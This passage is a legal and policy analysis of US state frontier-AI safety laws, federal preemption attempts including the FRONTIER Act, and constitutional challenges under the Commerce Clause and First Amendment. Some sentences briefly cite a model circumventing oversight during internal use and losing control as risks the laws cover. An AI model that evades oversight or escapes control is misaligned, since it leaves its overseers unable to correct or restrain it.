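The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, including those of California, New York and Illinois, asked the FTC to drop the statement. Their letter, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), quotes the commission's admission that "the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law". It also disputes the premise that the law distorts a model's otherwise neutral output. Developers shape outputs at every stage, from the choice of training data to reinforcement learning, and many train models to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general argue that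 such refusals do not make a model less accurate, and that consumers expect products to comply with the law.

The example of weapons is relevant to the frontier laws because a developer may promise in its framework that its models will refuse certain requests, and SB 53 then requires it to keep that promise. But the developer itself chose and published the rule, so the steering is neither imposed by the state nor hidden from consumers. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which serves the same purpose as Section 5. The FTC's theory would therefore hardly affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois, even if a court accepted it.

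The statement could still cause trouble for companies in other fields. A seller of hiring software, for example, would have to consider the risk of a federal deception case each time it adjusted a model to satisfy a state. If the state sued, the seller could use the FTC's reasoning as a defense, but the court would decide for itself whether that reasoning was correct.

### The March framework and the order's exceptions

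White House staff published their legislative recommendation on 20 March 2026. Axios describes it as a four-page list of priorities for Congress rather than a detailed plan. It calls for a single national standard but has no legal force until Congress passes a bill. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Broadband Breakfast reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the recommendation underscored the urgency of American leadership but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges.

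The order did not allow this recommendation to include preemption of otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal for Congress and do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Republican legislators cited the child safety exception when they asked the White House to ease its pressure on Utah's HB 286, but the exception gave them no legal protection.

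The exception for computing does not help the frontier laws much either. SB 53 uses the number of training operations to determine which models it covers, but it regulates developers' safety practices and reports. A state could claim that SB 53 is a law "relating to" AI compute, but the reference to data centers and permits suggests that the drafters had buildings and power supplies in mind.

### Whether the President can displace a state law

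An executive order instructs federal officials. A president can tell them to sue, write a report or propose a rule, but a private company's duties under state law stay the same unless some other source of federal authority changes them. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued in December 2025 that the President has no power to cancel state laws or stop states from regulating AI. The order's text is consistent with this, since it tells officials to act within existing law and asks for legislation to preempt state laws.

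Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the executive order with two cases of uniform national rules. Congress barred the states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, and sharply limited their power over emissions from new cars. The order has a similar aim, but statutes settled the matter in those industries, whereas the administration must defeat each state law separately in court.

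In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the leading case on preemption by agencies, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs authority from Congress to displace state law. The attorneys general cite the case against the FTC. The FCC lost even though the dispute concerned telephone companies, which are plainly within its field. The FCC's claim to regulate the training of AI models would be considerably weaker.

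Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*) that without Congress the President has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or to punish states for them. His claim about punishment is well supported, at least when the administration places a condition on a grant that the grant statute does not allow. His claim about challenges is overstated, because the federal government can sue a state whose law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010. To win, it must show such a conflict, and the President's opposition to the law is not enough.

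The order has not changed what developers must do under the three frontier laws. It has instead influenced legislators, who may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funds long before any court decides whether the threat was valid.

### The argument for one national standard

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that varying state laws make compliance inconsistent and costly, which harms innovation. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

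The argument about differing state laws fits the frontier laws poorly. It is stronger for a small company that sells the same hiring tool in 20 states, which could well struggle with 20 definitions of discrimination. When the CCIA made its count, SB 53 was the only enacted frontier law, and the two states that followed copied most of its definitions. The heavier duties in these laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the start-ups mentioned in the order are exempt from those duties. Large developers do face three sets of filings and different deadlines for reporting incidents, a real but modest burden for companies of that size.

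The attorneys general reply that states have long tried out policies that Congress later adopted, and that they acted on AI because Congress had not. They also note that the administration itself delayed the release of certain models because the models could find cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The administration had evidently concluded that some frontier models needed restraint, so its objection to the state laws is easier to defend as an argument that the federal government should set the limits than as an argument against having any.

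### The voluntary accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the White House turned to a voluntary accord with AI companies. The accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, so it cannot preempt state law, and a large frontier developer that signed it must still register in New York by 1 January 2027. California could not easily accept the accord in place of its own rules either, because SB 53 allows a federal substitute only for incident reporting.

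A company's public promise can have legal consequences even if it is voluntary. If a developer announced a safety commitment and secretly ignored it, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case under Section 5 without relying on the disputed theory about state laws. California could also sue if the announcement misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Neither could act against a company that declined to sign or openly withdrew.

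## Congress: from the ten-year moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress can displace state law directly, which the executive order could not do. Its members have made four main attempts since 2025, and none had become law by 4 December 2026. The first was a plain ban on state AI rules. The two most recent would have barred less state law and replaced state safety duties with federal ones.

### The ten-year moratorium and the defense bill

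In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have banned states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted general laws that treated AI like any other product. Under that ban, California could not have enforced SB 53, then still a bill, until 2035.

The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but allows only provisions that affect spending or revenue. Senate Republican leaders therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Attorneys general of both parties and a group of Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned it and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, Broadband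 Breakfast reports. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz, the ban's main advocate, also voted for removal once the ban's defeat was clear.

That November, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defense bill, which often carries unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. *ALERT* (2025), a statement from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the idea "politically-toxic" and said the coalition behind the 99–1 vote was already fighting it. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed support from some Democrats.

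### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have imposed a three-year freeze on some state laws and required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and undergo outside audits twice a year.

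According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate activities at or after a model's deployment. This distinction between development and deployment is hard to apply to a frontier law. SB 53's transparency report, for example, is due when a company releases a model but describes tests done before the release.

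Trahan's office said the draft would displace two California laws, AB 2013 on summaries of training data and parts of SB 942 on marking AI-generated content. It said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the clause could preempt all three frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them, but the sponsor's own account is better evidence.

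Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The opposition was much broader:

- The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, opposed any preemption of state power over AI development, MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports.
- Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that oversight would pass to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI.
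- On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Fiefia, warned that companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast.
- The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

Trahan was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Procedure was another obstacle. A single bill on so many subjects would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

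### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into three tiers. It measures their size, including affiliates, over the preceding 36 months.

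| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

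The spending test would cover a different group of companies from the state laws. A laboratory that earned $100 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $300 million on AI over three years would count as large in California but not under the federal bill.

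A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. These minimums, which no state law sets, could prevent a company from satisfying the law with a vague document. The Under Secretary could also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

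The yearly audit follows the Illinois text closely and would check whether a company has complied with its own framework. The largest developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass easily on a simple calculation, because the expected damage is $1 billion. Few people would call that risk acceptable. A failed assessment would not by itself block a release, but the company would have to describe its planned corrections. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic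 risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. None of the three enacted state laws contains a comparable power. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

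Two other provisions would fix weaknesses in the state laws. Developers would have to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face if the agents ran on a frontier model. The bill also caps the penalty for an ordinary violation at $1 million and counts each day as a separate violation, while the state laws leave unclear how to count violations that last more than a day. These penalties would apply to small frontier developers as well as large ones.

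### Section 9(b) and the word "new"

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including its test results;
- outside audits and verification related to that risk;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents.

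Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date, so it would bind the states until Congress changed it. Keith reports that Fiefia complained in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", a complaint that fits the draft better than the bill.

The meaning of "new" could decide whether existing state laws stay in force. It might cover only obligations that states create after the federal act, which would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force. It might also cover any obligation that a state law added to what developers already had to do, whenever the state passed it. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting such rules gives some support to the second reading, but the ban on enforcement could apply only to laws passed later.

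The sponsors evidently intended the second reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" the three state laws and names each one. But the summary is not part of the statute, and a judge who looks mainly at the text could give it little weight. Courts also often hesitate to displace state law when a federal statute is ambiguous. Deleting "new" or naming a cutoff date would have avoided the dispute.

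Even under the first reading, the timing is unclear. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028. If Congress passed the bill before then, a company could argue that the obligation was still new, although Illinois had already enacted the law.

The savings clauses preserve four kinds of state rule: general laws that do not target AI developers; rules for companies and people that deploy or use AI, as long as those rules put no duties on developers for training or release; laws protecting minors; and rules for a state's own purchase and use of AI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue under the federal act. New York's Attorney General could lose the penalties in her state's law but still seek $1 million a day under the federal act, although a suit by the federal government over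 the same violations would put hers on hold.

Section 9 defines "artificial intelligence developer" without a compute threshold. A state therefore could not require the developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations to publish a safety plan, even though the federal bill would not require it either.

But the three areas of disclosure, audits and incident reporting also omit the strictest kind of state rule, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, such as the one in SB 1047. Section 9(b) therefore does not clearly prevent a state from enacting such a ban. A developer could still argue in court that the ban conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders.

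Another weakness is that the bill could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Section 9 sets no starting date, so it would apply from enactment, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 and displaced SB 53, nobody would have to maintain a framework until the end of 2027. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits of AI, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

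### Trahan's floor and Obernolte's position

Trahan's outline, released on 19 November, would make section 9(b) a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face further disclosure requirements and audits if they use AI systems to create successor systems largely without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

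Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, which does not mean he rejected them. The disagreement matters because the original bill was a compromise in which Republicans accepted federal audits and emergency powers in return for giving companies one set of rules on catastrophic risk. Making the federal rules a floor would keep the federal duties but let states add to them.

Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unknown how a court would decide whether a state law is stricter. The court might compare single provisions or whole statutes. If it compared provisions, a developer might have to follow the federal incident rule and a state's audit rule, and might not know which rules applied until a judge ruled.

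### Four state rules under each version

The table compares two readings of H.R. 9925 with the November outline. The last column assumes that the federal duties stay at least as strict as in July and that the savings clauses remain.

| State rule | July bill, if "new" includes existing laws | July bill, if "new" means later laws only | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour report | Falls | Probably stands | Probably falls |
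| Illinois's audit | Falls | Probably stands | Doubtful |
| California's framework duty | Publication falls; compliance doubtful | Stands | Falls in part |
| Utah's child protection plan, if enacted | Stands | Stands | Stands |

New York and the federal rule both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The federal deadline starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The federal definition of an incident is broader because it includes thefts and losses of control that injure nobody. New York's rule is therefore less protective in scope and no more protective in timing. The state could answer that its own office gets the report directly, but its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports.

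Illinois requires the auditor to check compliance with the framework and with the rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The federal audit covers only the framework, but it gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. A company with high revenue and modest AI spending would need only the Illinois audit. A court could reasonably uphold the state rule for that company but find it preempted for one that also needs the federal audit.

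California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Publication is plainly a disclosure under section 9(b), but following the framework is not, so California might keep the power to penalize a company for breaking its own rules. The sponsors' summary, however, suggests they wanted to preempt the whole law. If federal law set only a floor, its minimum requirements would probably be stricter than California's, which prescribe only the subjects a framework must address. But California requires the framework to address a model's circumvention of oversight during internal use, which the federal list of subjects omits, so that requirement might survive on its own.

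Utah has not enacted the proposed requirement for a child protection plan, so any future version would count as new under any interpretation. The savings clause for minors should protect it, along with the reports of child safety incidents that Fiefia proposed. Section 9(b) might otherwise apply to those reports because its third area includes "safety or security incidents" of any kind. The clause does not protect Fiefia's public safety plan for catastrophic risk. The July bill would bar that plan, and the November outline would allow it only if it demanded more than the federal framework.

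The whistleblower rules in SB 53 and in Connecticut's act should survive all three versions, because Section 9(b) covers disclosures and reports by a developer, and an employee who goes to the authorities is not the developer. H.R. 9925 contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

### The case for one national rule

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the bill, argued when the June draft appeared that 50 different state laws could make America fall behind China. A more specific security argument is that the federal government has weapons laboratories and classified intelligence that no state can match. Reports about a model's ability to help with biological weapons are also sensitive, and every state office that holds them is another target for spies. H.R. 9925 gives up part of the advantage of limiting reports to federal agencies by letting any state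 attorney general opt in to the incident reports.

Matt Schruers of the CCIA told the December panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state. He gave the example of online safety, where some laws require age verification and also restrict the personal data a company could use to verify age, so a company may be unable to obey both requirements. The three frontier laws contain no such conflict. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the FRONTIER Act for sparing start-ups, but the state laws already spare them the heavier duties.

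The CCIA's $600 billion estimate of the budget gain from preemption also has little to do with frontier laws. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Federal revenue is roughly 17 percent of the economy's output, so that sum implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade. This would require that state laws substantially slow adoption, that preemption would remove the delay, and that faster adoption would raise taxable income by that much. If adoption rose by only half as much, the gain would fall by about half. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, most of which concern uses such as hiring and chatbots. Preemption limited to catastrophic risk, as in H.R. 9925, would produce only a small part of any gain.

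### The case for state rules

The states have acted faster than Congress. Illinois's SB 315 went from its first substantive amendment to final passage in 16 days, while Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law in the three years since the 2023 federal reporting order. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described state lawmakers as a "backstop" when Congress stalls. A temporary ban on state rules would be easier to defend if Congress had a record of updating technology laws on time.

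Fiefia also calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this argument, because it takes its framework from California, its registration system from New York and its compliance audit from Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, there would have been no enacted state models to borrow from. Supporters of a single rule could reply that the experiment has now produced a national standard and that further variation would add cost but yield little new information. This reply is plausible for filing deadlines but not for audits, since nobody has yet completed one under the Illinois law.

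Catastrophic risk crosses state lines, which is a reason for Congress to regulate it, and even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle it. But Congress can do so without forbidding stricter state rules. Alan Butler of EPIC argued similarly on the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. A company would then have little reason to fear the remaining state laws, unless a state later went further.

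Narrower preemption has won over some former opponents. The advocacy group Public Knowledge objected to the June draft but now backs the FRONTIER Act because the July version leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nathan Calvin, who defended SB 1047 and is now general counsel of Encode AI, called the bill an improvement on the draft but said important issues remained.

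### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. A broad ban on state AI laws is therefore unlikely to pass the House from January, and the industry will probably have to accept stronger federal duties to get any preemption.

A floor would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, as most bills do, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who wants a single national standard, could veto it. Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House, at least 31 more than the Democrats' total, and 67 in a full Senate, at least 11 more. Losing Obernolte, the bill's main Republican author, would make Republican votes harder to find, though his support would not guarantee them.

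The new majority has not decided how it will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

H.R. 9925 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. It is unconfirmed whether the hearing took place, and the bill had not passed the House by 4 December. If it lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number. Butler did not expect any comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year.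 Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

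## Interstate commerce and free speech: the constitutional objections

Until Congress preempts the state frontier laws, a developer that wants to avoid them has to persuade a court that they are unconstitutional. The two main arguments concern interstate commerce and free speech. It is unconfirmed whether any court has ruled on a constitutional challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, so predictions have to start from cases about other subjects, such as pork, pregnancy clinics and social media.

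### The three questions of the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this grant also limits the states, even where Congress has passed nothing, and they call the limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, divides the doctrine into three principles, as do Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Put as questions, they are:

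1. Does the law discriminate against businesses from other states? In 1935 the Supreme Court refused to enforce New York laws that barred out-of-state farmers from selling milk in the state unless they had received New York's minimum price. The laws took away the advantage of farmers with lower costs. Courts almost always strike down a law of this kind.
2. Does it control conduct wholly outside the state? In 1989 the Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighboring states.
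3. Does its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceed its local benefit? This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, although it could pack them more efficiently elsewhere. The Court held that a law that treats everyone alike stands unless its burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", and Arizona lost.

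### What the pork case decided

The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept with too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of such pigs. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost would first fall on farmers and processors in other places. Two farm groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farm production costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, and relied on the second and third questions. The lower courts dismissed the case without hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

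All nine justices rejected the farm groups' proposed "almost per se" rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behavior beyond their borders, and that the older price cases had been about discrimination.

The justices divided 5 to 4 on the third question, and the majority did not agree on its reasons. The farm groups had to win on two points for their case to go forward.

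| Justices | Did the complaint show a substantial burden? | Can courts weigh these costs against these benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Five justices thought the burden substantial and six thought courts could weigh it against the law's benefits, but only four thought both, so the farm groups lost. Each side in an AI case can therefore claim support from part of the result. Only four justices found the burden insufficient, not a majority as Perault and Ramaswamy write. The four dissenters would have sent the case back to the lower court, which could still have upheld the law, although Perault and Ramaswamy write that the dissenters would have invalidated it.

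*Ross* did not fully resolve the second question. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), where a plurality had refused to enforce an Illinois law that directly regulated securities sales wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Lower courts disagree about how much further the principle extends. According to the Civitas Institute, a few federal appeals courts apply it only to laws that control prices. In 2025, another appeals court applied the principle against a Minnesota law that regulated the prices drug makers charged wholesalers, even for sales outside the state, if a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug.

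The *Pike* test also still applies, mostly to detect hidden protectionism or to protect trucks and trains from conflicting state rules. The Court did not rule out other claims, but the challenger must first show a substantial burden on interstate commerce as a whole, not just harm to one company's preferred way of doing business.

### A model trained in Texas and used in New York

Suppose a large frontier developer based in San Francisco trains a model in a Texas data center, uses it internally for several months, and then sells access to customers in New York. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the developer.

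Neither law discriminates against this company. SB 53 falls most heavily on Californian companies, since several of the leading laboratories are there, which is the opposite of protectionism. New York's act treats developers alike wherever they are based, except that it exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York but not at universities in other states, such as Stanford. A challenger might object to this difference, and Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a law that burdens outsiders while exempting local developers would probably be unconstitutional. The exemption has little practical effect while no university trains models on this scale, and a court could fix the problem by extending it to universities elsewhere.

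SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models with a connection to California. The omission hardly matters for the San Francisco company, because its executives write the framework and decide on releases in California, and a state may regulate businesses within its borders even if their chips are elsewhere.

The omission matters more if the company is based in Austin and has no staff, customers or users in California. Read literally, SB 53 still covers that company, which would make the case similar to *Edgar*. California judges could avoid the conflict by reading the law narrowly, since they presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

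If the Austin company does sell its model in California, the transparency report resembles the pork rule, because the duty follows from a release that reaches the state's market. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are more open to challenge, because they concern what the company does in Texas with a model that no Californian can buy. California could reply that a model can injure Californians from anywhere if it escapes control or attacks a power grid. *Ross* cites an old rule that a state's power to prosecute outsiders depends on the harm their acts cause, or are meant to cause, within the state. But SB 53 requires the summaries whether or not such harm is likely.

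New York's scope clause avoids most of this difficulty because it requires some development, deployment or operation in the state. The San Francisco company chose to sell in New York. Its framework will describe work done in California and Texas, but Proposition 12 also governed the size of animal pens in other states.

The clause is harder to defend when someone other than the developer brings the model into New York. Perault and Ramaswamy give the example of a developer that publishes a model's weights under a license forbidding use in New York. If a New Yorker downloads it anyway, the model is "deployed" in the state. In *Ross*, the Court stressed that California regulated only products that companies chose to sell there, whereas this developer tried to keep its model out of New York. The developer would have a good argument against applying the act to that model, though not against the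 act as a whole.

The filing requirement raises less concern about regulating activity outside New York, because it restricts only activity within the state, and states routinely require outside companies to register before doing business. The accompanying levy is more open to challenge, because a separate line of cases requires state taxes and fees on interstate business to be fairly apportioned. If the state based each developer's share on worldwide revenue, a company that earned 5 percent of its revenue in New York would pay as much as an equally large company that earned half of its revenue there. Basing the shares on New York revenue would largely remove this objection.

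To illustrate the remaining question, the *Pike* balance, suppose that the RAISE Act costs all covered developers together $50 million a year and that the feared disaster would cost the country $100 billion. New Yorkers are about 6 percent of the population, so their proportional share of the loss would be $6 billion. Counting only local benefits, the act would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by about 0.8 percentage points ($50 million ÷ $6 billion). If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can show a judge the true figures, and the value of lives cannot be measured on the same scale as the cost of compliance.

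### The argument from Andreessen Horowitz and the reply

Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argue in detail that state rules on model development are invalid. They published their argument on 2 September 2025, so their examples were New York's June 2025 bill, Colorado's first AI law and a California bill on automated decisions, rather than SB 53.

Some critics argue that Congress governs the national AI market, while states may police harmful uses such as fraud within their borders and gain no extra power when Congress does nothing. In their view, state rules on AI development impose heavy costs on companies in other states, especially small ones, which cannot avoid those costs as pork producers could in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. They say residents get little safety in return, because the laws require protocols, assessments and audits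 rather than real protection. They conclude that the burden is clearly excessive and that much of it falls on conduct outside the state.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, considers the argument "legally dubious". In November 2025, in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, he had called it "legally meritless" as applied to the laws, including SB 53, named in a leaked draft of President Trump's order. He reads *Ross* as generally confining the doctrine to purposeful discrimination, which even the argument's supporters mostly do not allege. In his view, *Pike* does not support their argument either. Arizona's only interest in that case was the reputation of its melons, and the Court said it was not dealing with safety legislation, where states have long had more freedom to regulate.

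Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University takes a similar view in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). He said that the doctrine, at its core, applies to laws designed to benefit in-state companies at the expense of out-of-state ones.

The two sides disagree first about whether a challenger can win without showing discrimination. Bullock is right that such victories are rare, but *Ross* did not rule them out, and six justices were willing to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. He also cites Justice Gorsuch's remark that policy choices usually belong to the people and their representatives, but only Justices Thomas and Barrett joined that part of the opinion.

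Commentators also disagree about whether companies can avoid the cost. Gorsuch's opinion listed three options for pork producers: change all their farms, separate the pork bound for California, or stop selling there. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that a frontier developer lacks the second option, because training one model for California and another for everyone else would cost a billion dollars or more. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) argues that companies can avoid the cost, because platforms can now tailor their products by state.

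The dispute over the cost of separate training runs matters little for the enacted frontier laws. SB 53 does not prescribe how a model must behave, so a developer can train one model, write one framework and send it to several places. The cost would matter far more under a law that dictated a model's outputs or banned certain releases.

The size of the benefit is the most open question, and Perault and Ramaswamy are least persuasive on it. They claim that no provision of the New York bill strengthened protection against harm, yet they also complain that the bill could block the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban was itself a protection against harm. They also imagine a plaintiff bringing such a case, although only the Attorney General could have enforced the ban. New York later dropped the ban, so the complaint about paperwork fits the final act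 better, but the act's burden is also much smaller.

Their argument about start-ups has weakened in the same way, because the enacted frontier laws exempt small companies from the heavier duties. They cite a study which found that Europe's privacy law reduced small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent.

The firm has since turned to the problem of proof. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs and benefits well. This lack of data helps the states more than the firm, because the challenger has to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive. If nobody can measure the burden, the law normally stands.

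Challengers may be able to object to a law's reach on grounds other than the Commerce Clause. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* derives the ban on extraterritorial legislation from several clauses, and *Ross* mentions due process as another basis. Congress could also settle the matter by authorizing state rules that would otherwise burden interstate commerce, but it would have to do so unmistakably. A federal act that set only minimum standards would need to authorize such rules explicitly.

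### When a state may require a company to speak

The First Amendment protects both speech and the choice not to speak, and it covers companies. The outcome of a challenge to a transparency law can depend on which level of scrutiny the court applies, as Lawfare explains. Most laws fail strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while most survive the most lenient test.

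That lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost but not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose the possible court costs. Under the test, a state may compel a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception, such as public health.

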